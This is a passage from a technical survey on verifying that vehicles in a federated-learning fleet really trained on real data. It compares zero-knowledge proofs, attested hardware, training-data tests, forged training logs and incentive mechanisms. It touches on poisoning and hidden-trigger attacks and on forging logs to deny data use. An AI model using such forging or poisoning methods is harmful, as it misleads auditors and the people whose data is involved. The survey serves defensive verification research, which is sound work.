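A fleet could reduce the proving time by combining these proofs with random audits. Each vehicle would commit to its weights after every step, and a random draw would then choose five steps for it to prove. A vehicle that had skipped half the steps would have a 3% chance of passing. The guarantee is weaker than if every step were proved, because a vehicle that had skipped only a few would usually pass. The verifier would not see any images, but five proofs would still take almost two hours at Kaizen's speed.

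### What the proof establishes about the tenth vehicle

This kind of proof prevents most of the tenth vehicle's cheating. If the vehicle sends noise, returns the shared model or skips steps, it has no witness that satisfies the statement. It cannot reuse an old proof or a neighbour's, because the statement specifies the round and the vehicle. If it registers its 100 images but claims 9,000, the proof fails, provided the statement ties the claimed number to the registered dataset.

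The vehicle can still register ninety slightly altered copies of each image and run all 900 steps on them. The proof is then valid because every equation holds. It shows which bytes the vehicle used and which steps it ran, but not whether the bytes came from real, distinct photographs.

Padding a dataset with near-copies is harder to notice with a zero-knowledge proof than with replay, because the verifier never sees the images. The fleet could also require a proof that no two images are too similar, but checking every pair among 9,000 images would take about 40 million comparisons inside the proof.

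The high cost of proving does not deter padding either, if the fleet pays vehicles enough to cover it. In the earlier example, an honest vehicle spent 2 cents a round on training and earned 10 cents. If proving takes 1,000 times as much computing as training, the vehicle's costs rise to about 20 dollars a round, and it will take part only if the fleet pays more than 2 cents per image. At 2.5 cents per image, the tenth vehicle would make a profit of about 50 cents a round by reporting its 100 images honestly, and about 45 dollars by padding them to 9,000.

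Heiss and colleagues recognise that a participant can feed false data into a correct calculation. They see no practical solution without further trust assumptions when the participant controls the data source. *End-to-End Verifiable Decentralized Federated Learning* (Lee, Heiss and colleagues, 2024) extends the earlier design to check the authenticity of the data as well as the computation. Falafel relies on its auditor to verify the data's authenticity, so whether the tenth vehicle's padding succeeded would depend on what the auditor checks.

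## Training inside attested hardware

Attested hardware can check training with far less computing than a zero-knowledge proof, but participants have to trust the processor. Many processors have a protected area (a trusted execution environment, or enclave) that the rest of the computer can't tamper with. The processor can sign a statement identifying the code it loaded there. BlockFL relied on such hardware only for a trustworthy clock, whereas later systems use it to check the training.

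### Remote attestation step by step

Remote attestation lets a distant computer check the processor's statement. Between a server and a vehicle, it would work as follows.

1. The server sends the vehicle a new random number.
2. The vehicle loads the training program into the protected area. The processor takes a fingerprint of the program, its configuration and its starting state. This fingerprint is the measurement.
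3. The processor signs the measurement together with the random number and any extra data from the program, such as a fingerprint of the finished update.
4. The server checks the signature using the processor maker's keys, checks the random number, and compares the measurement with the value it expects.

Rizzini and colleagues write the measurement $m$ and the signed report $q$ as

$$m = H(\text{code} \,\|\, \text{config} \,\|\, \text{init}), \qquad q = \text{Sign}_{sk}(m \,\|\, \text{nonce} \,\|\, u)$$

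where $H$ is the fingerprint function, $\|$ joins pieces of data, $sk$ is the secret signing key, the nonce is the random number and $u$ is the extra data. A modified program produces a different measurement, and a report from an earlier round contains the wrong random number.

The server also needs a reliable source for the expected measurement. In *Papaya* (2021), a federated learning system where participants check a protected area on the server, the operator publishes the program's code and measurement in advance. Anyone can read the code, rebuild the program and confirm that its measurement matches the published one.

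### Whom the fleet has to trust

The signature's reliability depends on how well the maker controls its keys. *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (2025) explains that the maker endorses the key that signs each report, so anyone who could misuse that endorsement could pass off a fake processor as real. Rizzini and colleagues add that checking a report depends on the maker's services and on certificates that change over time, which makes old reports harder to audit.

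The fleet also has to trust whoever reviewed the program. A matching measurement shows that the vehicle loaded the expected code, but a qualified reviewer must confirm that this code does the declared training.

The hardware must also resist attacks by its owner. In cloud computing, attestation protects a customer from the company that runs the machine, but in a fleet the potential cheat owns the machine and can have physical access to it for years. Researchers have repeatedly extracted data from protected areas through side channels, which are indirect signals such as a processor's power readings.

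### Exclaves: protected areas without secrets

*VerifiableFL* (Guo, Paverd and colleagues, 2024, revised 2026) argues that ordinary enclaves are unsuitable for checking federated learning. One reason is that an enclave's measurement describes the program at launch and usually leaves out the dataset, so it reveals little about what happened in a later round.

The other reason is that attestation often depends on secrets in protected memory. Suppose a server checks a vehicle's report once, when the two open an encrypted connection, and then trusts everything that arrives over it. If the vehicle's owner extracts the connection's key through a side channel, the owner can send any update and the server will accept it as the attested program's output.

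Guo and colleagues therefore propose the exclave, a protected area that guarantees only integrity. Outside software cannot change the code or data in an exclave, but the design assumes that the owner can read all of it. The only secret is the key that signs the reports. It stays in a separate security processor that the exclave's software cannot read, so leaked memory doesn't help anyone forge a report.

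Giving up secrecy costs a vehicle little, since the images in its exclave already belong to its owner.

### From signed records to a graph

VerifiableFL divides each round into tasks and runs each one in an exclave. Each vehicle trains the model and then adds random noise to its update for privacy. The server averages the updates to produce the next shared model. After each task, the security processor signs a record containing fingerprints of the code and of every input and output.

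An auditor collects the records, discards any with an invalid signature, and builds the dataflow graph by linking two records wherever the output of one is the input of another. In an honest round, the graph runs from the shared model to each vehicle's training record, then to its noise record, the averaging record, and the next shared model. The auditor doesn't need to trust the service that stores the records, because an altered record fails the signature check and a missing one leaves a gap in the graph.

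Before training, each vehicle puts its images on a disk protected by a Merkle tree, the structure described in the section on zero-knowledge proofs. The exclave checks each block against the tree as it reads the disk. The training record includes the tree's final fingerprint, combined with a random value, as the commitment to the dataset. Auditors can use this commitment to check whether the dataset changed, without seeing any images.

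| What a participant does | What the auditor finds |
|---|---|
| Changes the training or averaging code | A code fingerprint that is not on the approved list |
| Alters an update on its way to the server | An input that no earlier record produced |
| Skips the noise, or leaves a vehicle out of the average | A graph with missing records or links |
| Swaps its dataset between rounds | A different dataset commitment |
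| Skips a required data-cleaning step | A training dataset that the cleaning task never produced |

These checks hold however many participants cheat, whereas a committee that replays training needs an honest majority. But VerifiableFL detects cheating rather than preventing it, so a bad update can enter the average before an auditor finds it. Auditing simulated records from 100 participants over 1,000 rounds took 19 seconds, or about 20 milliseconds per round, and 162 megabytes of storage. A fleet could therefore reduce this risk by checking the vehicles' records before it averages their updates.

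### What VerifiableFL costs

Guo and colleagues tested the system with four participants on rented cloud machines. They trained the language models GPT-2 and DistilGPT2 on NVIDIA H100 graphics processors, which have their own protected mode, and the other models on AMD server processors with 32 virtual cores per participant. The table shows how much training throughput fell compared with the same work on unprotected machines.

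| Model | Hardware | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT2, 82 million weights | H100 | 6% |
| GPT-2, 124 million weights | H100 | Under 10% |
| MobileBERT, 25 million weights | Server processor | 5% |
| BERT, 110 million weights | Server processor | 9% |
| VGG9, an image network | Server processor | 9% |
| LeNet, a small image network | Server processor | 11% |

Running the same software in ordinary protected virtual machines, without a record for each task, reduced throughput by 1% to 7%. LeNet slowed the most because its training is so short that fixed overhead takes up a larger share of the run.

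Signing a record took 4 milliseconds. Fingerprinting the data took 687 milliseconds per gigabyte, or about 140 milliseconds for a 200-megabyte update. Reading images from the protected disk slowed the most relative to normal, with 62% lower throughput.

By comparison, a zero-knowledge proof of one vehicle's round would take about 37 hours at Kaizen's speed. At the earlier figure of 2 cents per training round, a 12% loss of throughput would cost an honest vehicle about 0.3 cents more per round.

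### No processor yet supports exclaves in full

Rizzini and colleagues object that no commodity hardware supports VerifiableFL, the most complete design they reviewed. On current AMD server processors, a protected virtual machine uses a secret key to communicate with the security processor. Someone who extracted that key could pose as the virtual machine and request attestation reports. A VerifiableFL exclave would instead use a page of memory that only it and the security processor can access. This requires a change to AMD's firmware, which Guo and colleagues cannot make themselves.

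Guo and colleagues therefore built a prototype in which a virtual security chip does the signing. The chip is software inside the same virtual machine, running at a higher privilege level than the training. This puts a signing key back in software, and they describe the prototype as slightly less secure than the full design. The prototype's speed is a good guide to that of real exclaves, since a report from AMD's own security processor took less than 7 milliseconds.

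Even a finished exclave would be vulnerable to a participant who physically extracted keys from the security processor, since they could then sign records for training that never happened. Guo and colleagues assume that nobody will extract the keys this way, because it takes too much money and expertise.

### Three cheaper designs

Other systems put less of the work inside protected hardware, mainly because training there is slow. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) notes that most available protected areas are on the main processor, where training large models is often impractical because they need a graphics processor.

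Li and colleagues (2024) moved the protected hardware from the vehicle to the server. As Rizzini and colleagues describe the scheme, the participant trains on any computer, and the server then repeats some randomly chosen epochs and accepts the update only if the results match. A protected area on the server performs the non-linear operations, such as ReLU, and sends the matrix multiplications to an ordinary graphics processor. Checking VGG19, a large image network, took 21.4 seconds.

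The vehicle trains entirely outside the server's protected area, and the epochs that the server doesn't pick never enter it. Repeating even one epoch requires all of a vehicle's images, which travel into the protected area over an encrypted connection. The scheme therefore depends on secrecy in the way that Guo and colleagues want to avoid. A server operator who can read protected memory through a side channel can see the images. The vehicle and the server may also round their calculations differently, so the comparison faces the same problem as proof-of-learning.

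*Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents Sentinel, which runs a recorder in TrustZone, the protected area on many Arm processors, while training runs outside that area. Sentinel adds instructions to the training program that report each important step to the recorder. The recorder logs which functions the program calls and in what order, and tracks the weights, gradients and loss. The program must make its settings and loaded dataset read-only before training starts. At the end of the round, the device signs the record, the update and the server's random number. The server then checks that the steps occurred in the right order and that, for example, only the normal update step changed the weights.

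Zhang and colleagues measured the overhead on a Raspberry Pi 5, a single-board computer. Training took about 9% to 20% longer, memory use rose by less than 1%, and the server checked each record in under 7 milliseconds. With MobileNetV3, an image network designed for phones, one pass over 256 small images took 18.2 seconds instead of 15.2. At that rate, five passes over 1,000 images would take about six minutes instead of five.

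Because training runs outside the protected area, Sentinel's result depends on the extra instructions and on the privileged software that controls access to memory. Zhang and colleagues considered an attacker who breaks into a device remotely through a software flaw. A car's owner is a stronger opponent, because they might be able to replace the privileged software. The tests also covered only sabotage, not free-riding. In simulations with 100 participants, attacks that planted hidden triggers never succeeded against Sentinel.

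According to Rizzini and colleagues, SecureFL, by Kuznetsov, Chen and Zhao (2021), trains only the last layers inside TrustZone and averages the updates in a protected area on the server. The participants attest the server, and the server attests each participant's device on behalf of the others. The earlier layers and image loading stay outside TrustZone, so a vehicle could feed invented values into the protected layers, make up the changes to the earlier ones, and still produce a genuine attestation report.

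| Design | Inside protected hardware | Outside it | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerifiableFL | Every task that changes the model | Message passing, storage of records, collection of images | 5% to 11% lower throughput |
| Li and colleagues | The server's repeat of sampled epochs, apart from matrix multiplications | All training on the vehicle | 21.4 seconds per check for VGG19 |
| Sentinel | The recorder | The training itself | 9% to 20% longer training |
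| SecureFL | The last layers and the server's averaging | Earlier layers, loading of images | About 5 seconds per round for small networks |

### What a vehicle's computer can support

None of these systems ran on a car's computer. Sentinel's Raspberry Pi comes closest, since it uses an Arm processor, as many car computers do. A car with TrustZone would still need remote attestation. *Shielding Federated Learning Systems against Inference Attacks with ARM TrustZone* (2022) notes that TrustZone does not have it built in, so the manufacturer has to add it with extra software or a separate security chip.

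VerifiableFL would be harder to fit into a car. The prototype needs protected virtual machines, and its fastest tests used a graphics processor built for data centres. A car could instead combine its main processor's protected area with an ordinary graphics processor, as *Towards TEE-Certified DP* proposes for private training. The protected area would keep the model and the random choices, send the gradient calculations to the graphics processor, and repeat a random sample of them to catch errors. Because only a sample is checked, the guarantee would be probabilistic, but the images would never leave the car.

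The fleet would also have to handle older cars that can't attest their updates. If it accepts unattested updates, a cheater can pose as an older car, and if it rejects them, it loses the older cars' data.

### Handing the training to another computer

A car with a weak computer could send its training to a roadside unit or a cloud service. The owner of the data, like the fleet, then can't be sure that the training was done as prescribed. *When FL Clients Cannot Train* (Alkharsh, Abadi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 29 systems in which another party does some or all of a participant's training. Only three of them verify that this party did the prescribed work, and a fourth does so in part. Fourteen do not, and the publications on the other 11 do not report whether they do.

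Of the three, only WW-FL also ties the result to the current round and makes acceptance depend on the check. A system designed for vehicles, which splits the model between the car and a server, protects privacy but provides none of these three guarantees.

Alkharsh and colleagues also tested whether authenticating messages is enough to verify training. A Raspberry Pi handed part of its training to a workstation, which attached a code to each reply using a key that the two shared. All 24 attempts by an outsider to alter, replay or mismatch messages failed. But when the workstation itself cheated 180 times, by skipping work, reusing old results, reversing gradients or substituting other values, every reply passed, because the code proved only who sent the reply and not how it was calculated. Reusing old results cut the workstation's computing by a median of 56%.

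Attestation could fill that gap by showing which program the other computer ran. However, an exclave would be a poor choice if the car sends its images unencrypted, because the computer's operator can read everything inside it. Delegated training needs a protected area that keeps data secret, which brings a risk of leaks through side channels.

### The tenth vehicle in an exclave

VerifiableFL would stop the tenth vehicle from sending noise, returning the shared model unchanged or skipping steps, because no approved program would produce a record of such an update. Replaying last round's record would also fail, because it names the previous shared model. As with a zero-knowledge proof, the sample count needs protection too, so the training program would have to count the images and include the number in its record.

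Attested hardware also offers some protection against a car that registers under nine names. Rizzini and colleagues found that none of their 13 systems fully solves this problem, but they mention attested identities as one remedy. Each AMD security processor has its own signing key, so a fleet using such chips could accept one participant per chip, and the car would need nine chips to register nine names.

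Padding still works against the basic system, because training on altered copies produces valid records. The tenth vehicle would profit by about 70 cents a round, slightly less than under proof-of-learning.

Unlike the earlier schemes, an exclave makes it practical to search for the copies without showing anyone the images. Guo and colleagues include an optional cleaning task, which they used to remove abusive text from the training data. It took 257 seconds per participant, a 2% overhead on training GPT-2. A fleet could require a similar task to remove near-duplicate images before training. By comparing short fingerprints, an ordinary processor could make the 40 million comparisons in seconds, though they would burden a zero-knowledge proof. The auditor would then check that the vehicle trained on the output of that task. If the filter worked, the tenth vehicle's count would fall back to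 about 100.

Guo and colleagues did not test such a filter, and cheats would look for alterations strong enough to get past it. The filter would also discard many pictures taken by an honest car stuck in traffic for an hour, although the model would learn little from them.

The filter, like a search for replayed images, would miss pictures copied from another car or generated by computer. The program reads whatever files the owner has put on the disk and cannot verify that the car's own camera took them.

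## Evidence that the claimed data were used and are real

Showing that a vehicle trained on its claimed data requires evidence that it fixed its dataset beforehand, that it used that dataset, and that the dataset consists of genuine observations. Commitments provide evidence that the dataset was fixed, while replays, zero-knowledge proofs and attested records provide evidence that it was used. None of these methods provides evidence that the data are genuine, so the tenth vehicle's padding passes every check that covers only the computation.

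### Choi and colleagues' proof of training data

Statistical tests can also give evidence of use, with much less computing than a proof. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, define a proof of training data as any protocol that convinces a verifier which data produced a model. They had in mind auditors of large AI models, who would receive a transcript from the developer containing the data, training code and checkpoints, and look for signs that it is false. Proof-of-learning only has to stop cheats that want to save computing, while a proof of training data also has to stop a developer that would spend extra computing to hide what it trained on.

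In their protocol, the dataset itself determines the order of training. The developer takes a fingerprint of every item, joins the fingerprints, adds a number of its own choice and takes a fingerprint of the result:

$$s = H\big(H(d_1)\,\|\,H(d_2)\,\|\cdots\|\,H(d_a)\,\|\,s_{\text{rand}}\big)$$

Here $d_1$ to $d_a$ are the items, $H$ is the fingerprint function, $\|$ joins pieces of data and $s_{\text{rand}}$ is the chosen number. The seed $s$ fixes the random starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one pixel of one image produces an unrelated order.

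This blocks a known attack on proof-of-learning, in which a cheat calculates artificial images that push the weights from one invented checkpoint to the next. To calculate such an image, the cheat has to know the weights at that step, but those weights depend on the order of the images, which itself depends on what the images are. In a fleet, the shared model supplies the starting weights, so the seed would fix only the order. The fleet could replace the developer's number with the round number and the vehicle's identity, as in the random audits.

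### Testing what the model has memorised

A model usually does better on items it has just trained on than on similar items it has never seen. Choi and colleagues measure this memorisation for an item $d$ and weights $W$ as

$$M(d, W) = \frac{1}{|D_v|}\sum_{d' \in D_v} L(d', W) - L(d, W)$$

where $L$ is the model's error and $D_v$ is a set of held-out items. The held-out items come from the end of the seed's order, so the developer cannot choose them freely. In honest training, memorisation of an item jumps at the first checkpoint after the model trains on it, and then fades. The verifier runs a sample of items through neighbouring checkpoints and looks for the jump where the transcript says it should be.

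The verifier can use the same data to estimate how much training the developer could have skipped. Suppose 10% of held-out items fall below a certain level of change in memorisation. Items the model was trained on should rarely fall below that level, but skipped items will do so as often as held-out ones. If 5% of the claimed items fall below it, the developer skipped at most half of the claimed data. A high estimate doesn't prove skipping, but the verifier can use it to choose which part of the run to replay.

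The main experiments trained the language model GPT-2 on 8.8 billion tokens (word fragments) of web text, with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps.

| What a dishonest developer does | What the tests show |
|---|---|
| Joins two unrelated training runs | The weights jump, and memorisation of earlier data stops abruptly |
| Invents checkpoints by blending two real ones | The expected jump in memorisation is missing |
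| Skips 5%, 50% or 95% of a segment's data | The estimate separates these segments from honest ones |
| Adds 50% more undeclared text, or 5% of a different kind | Memorisation looks normal, but the weights move unusually far |

The tests needed only 1% of the training data, and Choi and colleagues estimate that they take 1.3% of the computation used in the original training. The tests still miss small additions to the data, including the few examples needed to plant a hidden trigger. The experiments covered only language models, and Choi and colleagues expect that models trained with many passes over a small dataset, as image models often are, may need a different test.

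A vehicle's dataset is also small. One percent of a GPT-2 segment is nearly five million tokens, but 1% of 1,000 images is only ten. The fleet would therefore have to test most of a vehicle's images, and the verifier would see them.

The test might expose the tenth vehicle by accident. If the vehicle registers ninety near-copies of each image, the held-out set also consists of copies. The model then does equally well on the claimed and held-out files, so the vehicle appears never to have trained on its data. An honest vehicle that photographed one street all day could fail in the same way. If the fleet used its own held-out images instead, a vehicle could train on its 100 originals, skip the other 8,900 files and still appear to have memorised them all.

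### Training Witnesses

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, September 2026) is a system that combines lightweight fingerprints of every training step with an occasional replay. It uses a program that runs alongside the training.

1. Before each step, it records fingerprints of the weights, the batch of data and the optimiser's state, meaning the running averages that many training methods keep.
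2. After the step, it records fingerprints of the new weights and state.
3. It calculates a random number from these records to decide whether to replay the step. The trainer cannot predict the number, so it cannot confine its cheating to steps that nobody checks.
4. If the step is chosen, the program repeats it on the trainer's own processor and compares the results.
5. It signs the records, links them to the previous ones and changes its signing key.

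The program takes a fingerprint of the weights by multiplying each weight matrix by a fixed, much narrower matrix. Liu and Sharma prove that any change leaving this fingerprint intact must alter many weights at once, which makes a replay more likely to detect it.

The replay happens on the trainer's machine, so the verifier checks only the signed chain and does not need the data. Someone who holds a particular text can also ask whether the run used it. Ordinary replay schemes do not have these advantages.

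Liu and Sharma measured the overhead on a language model with 2 billion weights, trained on two data-centre processors. When 1% of steps were replayed, training took at most 19% longer and needed at most 11% more memory. These conditions were favourable, because the system did much of its copying while the processors were waiting for each other. The system's measured detection rates closely matched the theory, and it caught almost every attempt to add, remove or swap enough data to poison a model. In the same comparison, Choi and colleagues' memorisation test did not reliably detect added data.

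The weak point is the program that signs the records, because the trainer controls the computer it runs on. Liu and Sharma obfuscate the program to hide its keys, and assume that the trainer cannot forge, extract or alter it. Their formal proof also allows a stronger design, in which a cryptographic proof shows that the program ran correctly, but they used obfuscation for speed. A car's owner has years to reverse-engineer such a program, so a fleet would do better to run it in attested hardware.

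The proof also allows each trainer one attempt per run and counts an abandoned run as a failure. Otherwise a cheating trainer could restart until no replay checked a false step. A fleet that applied this rule strictly would reject an honest car whose computer restarted halfway through a round.

Replaying 1% of steps also suits long runs better than short ones. A vehicle's round has only 100 steps, so 37% of rounds would have no steps replayed. To have a 95% chance of catching a vehicle that skipped ten steps, the program would have to replay about 26% of all steps.

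### Different data can give almost the same update

A log that passes a replay shows that the recorded data could have produced the recorded weights, but other data might have produced them too. In the one-weight example from the section on zero-knowledge proofs, three different pairs of input and answer gave the same new weight. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) extended this point to neural networks in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*. They call two datasets forgeable if training on either can give the same weights, up to a small error at each step.

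A training step uses only the average gradient of a batch. For a batch $B$ and a different batch $B'$, the forger needs

$$\left\lVert \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x\in B}\nabla L(x,W) - \frac{1}{|B'|}\sum_{x\in B'}\nabla L(x,W) \right\rVert \le \epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is an error small enough to pass as rounding. Thudi and colleagues search for $B'$ by drawing many random batches from the permitted data and keeping the closest. They also prove that if two datasets come from the same source, the chance of finding a match approaches certainty as the batches grow. Larger batches have averages closer to the overall average, and so closer to one another.

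Thudi and colleagues studied unlearning, in which a company removes the influence of someone's data from a model. A company could keep its model, replace every batch in the training log that contained the data, and present the edited log as evidence that the run never used them. They conclude that a training log cannot formally prove that a run did not use a given item.

*Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri, 2023) uses the forging method to challenge membership inference tests, which estimate whether a model was trained on a particular item. If someone presented such a test as evidence that a company had used their photograph, the company could answer with a forged log that leaves the photograph out. Kong and colleagues tried 200 candidate batches of 100 images at each step, and reused the forgeries across many images to save computing. They produced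 valid forged logs for at least 98.8% of the training images in MNIST and 87.8% of those in CIFAR-10. The method fails for unusual images, because no combination of ordinary ones has the same effect on the weights.

### How hard forging is in practice

Kong and colleagues counted a forgery as valid if the forged weights were close to the real ones and membership tests gave the same answers for both. A verifier that replays the log can apply a stricter standard. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) compares the errors of forged batches with the errors that arise when different processors repeat an honest step, using four networks with 1,601 to 5.7 million weights.

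When the forger had to replace a whole batch, the forging error was at least 10,000 times the largest honest error in the two more precise number formats tested, and about 100 times in a coarser 16-bit format. When the forger replaced only one image, the forging error was sometimes about the same size as the honest error in batches of 100 with the coarse format, but could be nearly 100,000 times as large in batches of 2,000 with the most precise format. Forging was easiest for images that the model already handled well, since these hardly change the weights.

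An informed verifier could therefore catch the known attacks if it set the tolerance correctly. Suliman and colleagues describe a verifier whose repeated runs on one graphics processor differ by about one part in 100 million. With its tolerance set at that level, it would reject an honest run from an older processor, because the difference between the two processors' results can be 100 times larger. A vehicle fleet contains many kinds of processor, so its verifier would face this problem constantly.

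Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, explain mathematically why forgeries are rare. They calculate how much of the space of possible data would imitate a given gradient to within $\epsilon$. Under mild conditions, this volume shrinks at least as fast as

$$\epsilon^{(d-r)/2}$$

where $d$ is the number of values in one data item and $r$ is a smaller number that depends on the model. If $d-r$ is 10, a tolerance 100 times tighter shrinks the volume by a factor of ten billion. Dixit and colleagues infer that a forger must use untypical data, which statistical tests could detect. Their result concerns data drawn at random, however, and a forger searches deliberately.

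A fleet can make forging much harder by requiring vehicles to register their images in advance and by fixing the order with a seed, so that a forger can't pick a convenient batch for each step. If a vehicle trained on a neighbour's photographs and attributed the update to its own, its registered images would have to match that update in an order it did not choose. The tenth vehicle doesn't need to forge anything, because it trains on the files it registered.

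### Why a proof about computation cannot show that images are real

A fingerprint function accepts any string of bytes. It takes as long to process a photograph as a computer-generated image of the same size, and the result doesn't show which one it was. Replays, zero-knowledge proofs and attested records all start from these bytes, so they can't show whether an image of a street was taken by a camera on a real street.

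*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) covers more of a dataset's history than most designs. The trainer commits to the data and to a manifest listing its sources, preprocessing code and eligibility rules. A shared seed then selects the batches, or the trainer proves in zero knowledge that hidden batches belong to the committed data. The commitment prevents the trainer from changing the data or the manifest later. But if the manifest says that the images came from a car's front camera, the proof shows only that the trainer committed to that statement.

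Someone other than the trainer has to provide evidence of where the data came from. Sharma's master's thesis, *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training* (2026), considers a case in which a bank suspects a financial technology company of training a model on stolen records. The bank publishes a commitment to the records it has authorised. The company commits to its training data and proves that it trained correctly, and an auditor checks each training sample against the bank's commitment without seeing either dataset.

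The check adds 20 kilobytes and 4.5 milliseconds per sample, so 1,000 samples would need about 20 megabytes and 4.5 seconds. Sharma tested only simple linear models with up to 23 inputs, and the protocol does not yet prove that the two kinds of commitment it uses cover the same data. The samples are genuine only if the bank's records are. A fleet has no equivalent of the bank, because only the car has its pictures.

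### Signed camera images and searches for copies

A chip inside the camera could authenticate each image by signing it when it is taken, along with the time, the place and a running number. The training program would accept only images with valid signatures, and attested hardware or a zero-knowledge proof would show that it had checked them. Altered copies would have no valid signature and exact copies would repeat a number, so the tenth vehicle's 9,000 files would count as 100.

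None of the training schemes described so far used cars with such cameras, so they don't show that a fleet could rely on signatures today. The fleet would have to ask each manufacturer whether a car's cameras sign their images, whether the signing key stays inside the camera, and whether outsiders can check the signatures. Cars without signing cameras would have to stay out of the training or contribute unsigned images.

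If the car resizes or crops a signed image, the signature becomes invalid, so the program that checks signatures must also do the resizing and cropping. A cheat could still point the camera at a screen, and the camera would sign whatever the screen showed.

Finding copied images requires no special cameras. One fingerprint per image exposes exact copies, both within one car's data and between cars. To match between cars, the fingerprints must not contain random values, so anyone who already has a photograph can check whether a car registered it. Finding near-copies requires a program that can read the images, such as the filter described in the section on attested hardware, and that program would also have to compare images from different cars.

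When two cars submit the same picture, the search does not reveal who took it, so the fleet might credit whichever registered it first.

### Rewarding agreement with other people's data

Economists and computer scientists have tried to remove the incentive to invent data by comparing each participant's data with everyone else's and rewarding agreement. Chen, Zhu and Kandasamy (2023), in *Mechanism Design for Collaborative Normal Mean Estimation*, studied a simple case in which several organisations want to estimate the same average. Each reading costs money, and each organisation wants to minimise its squared error plus its spending.

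Suppose 25 organisations want to estimate the same mean from readings with a standard deviation of 10, and each organisation's penalty is its expected squared error plus 0.01 for every reading it collects. An organisation working alone would collect 100 readings, for a penalty of 2. If all 25 share their data, each needs to collect only 20 readings and the penalty falls to 0.4. But an organisation that collects nothing and uses the other 480 readings has a penalty of only 0.21. Requiring 20 readings in return for access doesn't prevent this, because the organisation can invent them.

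Chen and colleagues remove the advantage by returning worse data to organisations whose submissions look different.

1. Each organisation submits its readings.
2. For each organisation, the system draws 20 readings at random from the others' data.
3. It compares the average of these 20 with the average of the organisation's submission.
4. It returns the 20 readings unchanged and adds random noise to the rest. The noise has variance

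$$\eta^2 = \alpha^2\,(\bar{Y} - \bar{Z})^2$$

where $\bar{Y}$ is the submission's average, $\bar{Z}$ is the average of the 20 readings, and $\alpha^2$ is a constant that is more than 20 in this example.

5. The organisation combines everything it has, giving noisy readings less weight.

| What an organisation submits | Average squared difference | Noise variance, at least | Value of a noisy reading compared with a clean one |
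|---|---|---|---|
| 20 honest readings | 10 | 200 | About a third |
| Two readings, each copied ten times | 55 | 1,100 | About a twelfth |
| 20 honest readings from a place where the true average is 10 higher | 110 | 2,200 | About a twenty-third |

Copying two readings does not make their average more accurate, so the second organisation gains nothing from its 18 extra entries. Unlike the earlier schemes, this one evaluates a dataset by its accuracy and ignores its size. Chen and colleagues prove that if every other organisation collects 20 readings and reports them truthfully, an organisation does best by doing the same. When they all do so, their combined penalty is at most twice the lowest possible.

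They also designed a version closer to federated learning, in which participants must use the estimate they receive. The designer can bring its combined penalty arbitrarily close to the minimum. The guarantee fails if participants can improve the estimate with their own data, as a car could by retraining the shared model on its images.

### Comparing images instead of averages

Averages are too crude for photographs, so *A Cramér-von Mises Approach to Incentivizing Truthful Data Sharing* (Clinton, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares whole distributions. A neural network first turns each image into a list of numbers, called features. For each feature, the system picks one random value from the other participants' data and compares the share of the participant's values below it with the share of the others' values below it. The participant's penalty is the squared difference between these shares,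 averaged over the features. In one version, the system mixes some of the others' data into the participant's submission before comparing, which makes truthful reporting the best choice to within a small margin that shrinks as the total amount of data grows.

In one test of Clinton and colleagues' method, a participant with 1,000 photographs of flowers added 1,000 images from a generator that used the real ones as models, and its penalty rose from 0.0002 to 0.0032. In another, adding 2,500 imitations from a language model to 2,500 real sentences raised the penalty from 0.00003 to 0.0005. The method could therefore detect generated images that a search for copies would miss. Standard statistical tests also raised the penalty for fakes in these experiments. In simpler simulations, however, each standard test rewarded at least one kind of invented data, while this method penalised all of them.

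### Assumptions that vehicles on different roads would break

Both mechanisms assume that everyone's data come from the same source. In the last row of the table above, an honest participant whose true average differs from the others' gets noisier data than one that copied two readings ten times. More readings would not help the honest participant, because the difference is real. It could do better by inventing readings close to what it expects the others to report. A car that drives on snowy mountain roads would be in this position in a fleet of town cars, and would have an incentive to hide the pictures most useful for training the shared model.

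*Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) notes a weakness in many incentive designs, which treat data as interchangeable and assume that a model's accuracy depends only on the total number of samples.

*Incentivizing Truthful Collaboration in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Chakarov, Tsoy and colleagues, 2024) finds that participants have another reason to lie when their data differ. In one example, four participants average their updates, and the shared model settles at a value of 1.25. One participant would prefer 0. By tripling its updates, it moves the result to about 0.94, which makes the model better for itself and worse for a participant that prefers 2. The paper proposes payments between participants that make honest updates nearly the best choice, as long as the sizes of the participants' average updates differ by no more than a fixed limit. The payments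 worked in experiments on handwriting, tweets and Shakespeare's plays. The main analysis covers participants that enlarge their updates or add noise, but not free-riders that submit almost nothing.

The mechanisms also treat samples as independent, but consecutive frames from one vehicle's drive are nearly identical, so 1,000 of them may contain no more information than a few dozen separate photographs. The system has to read every participant's data or features, which federated learning is meant to avoid. An attested program could compare the data without showing anyone the images, but it would need data from many cars at once.

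The guarantees also depend on the other participants being honest. *Incentivizing Truthful Data Contributions in a Marketplace for Mean Estimation* (2025) shows that if nobody else supplies data, a participant can invent its own without losing any payment. *Collaborative Mean Estimation Among Heterogeneous Strategic Agents* (2024) proves that no useful mechanism for this problem makes honesty the best choice regardless of what the others do. If the tenth vehicle registers under nine names, it makes up half of the participants, and much of the data used to check each of them is its own. Like payment by Shapley value, these mechanisms accept copied contributions, because photographs copied from another car look exactly like genuine data.

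A fleet could reduce the problem of different roads by comparing cars driven in the mountains only with each other. Each group would then need enough honest members for a reliable comparison, and one owner could more easily fill a small group with false identities. The fleet would also need to know where each car had been, and without a signed location record it would have to rely on the car's own report.
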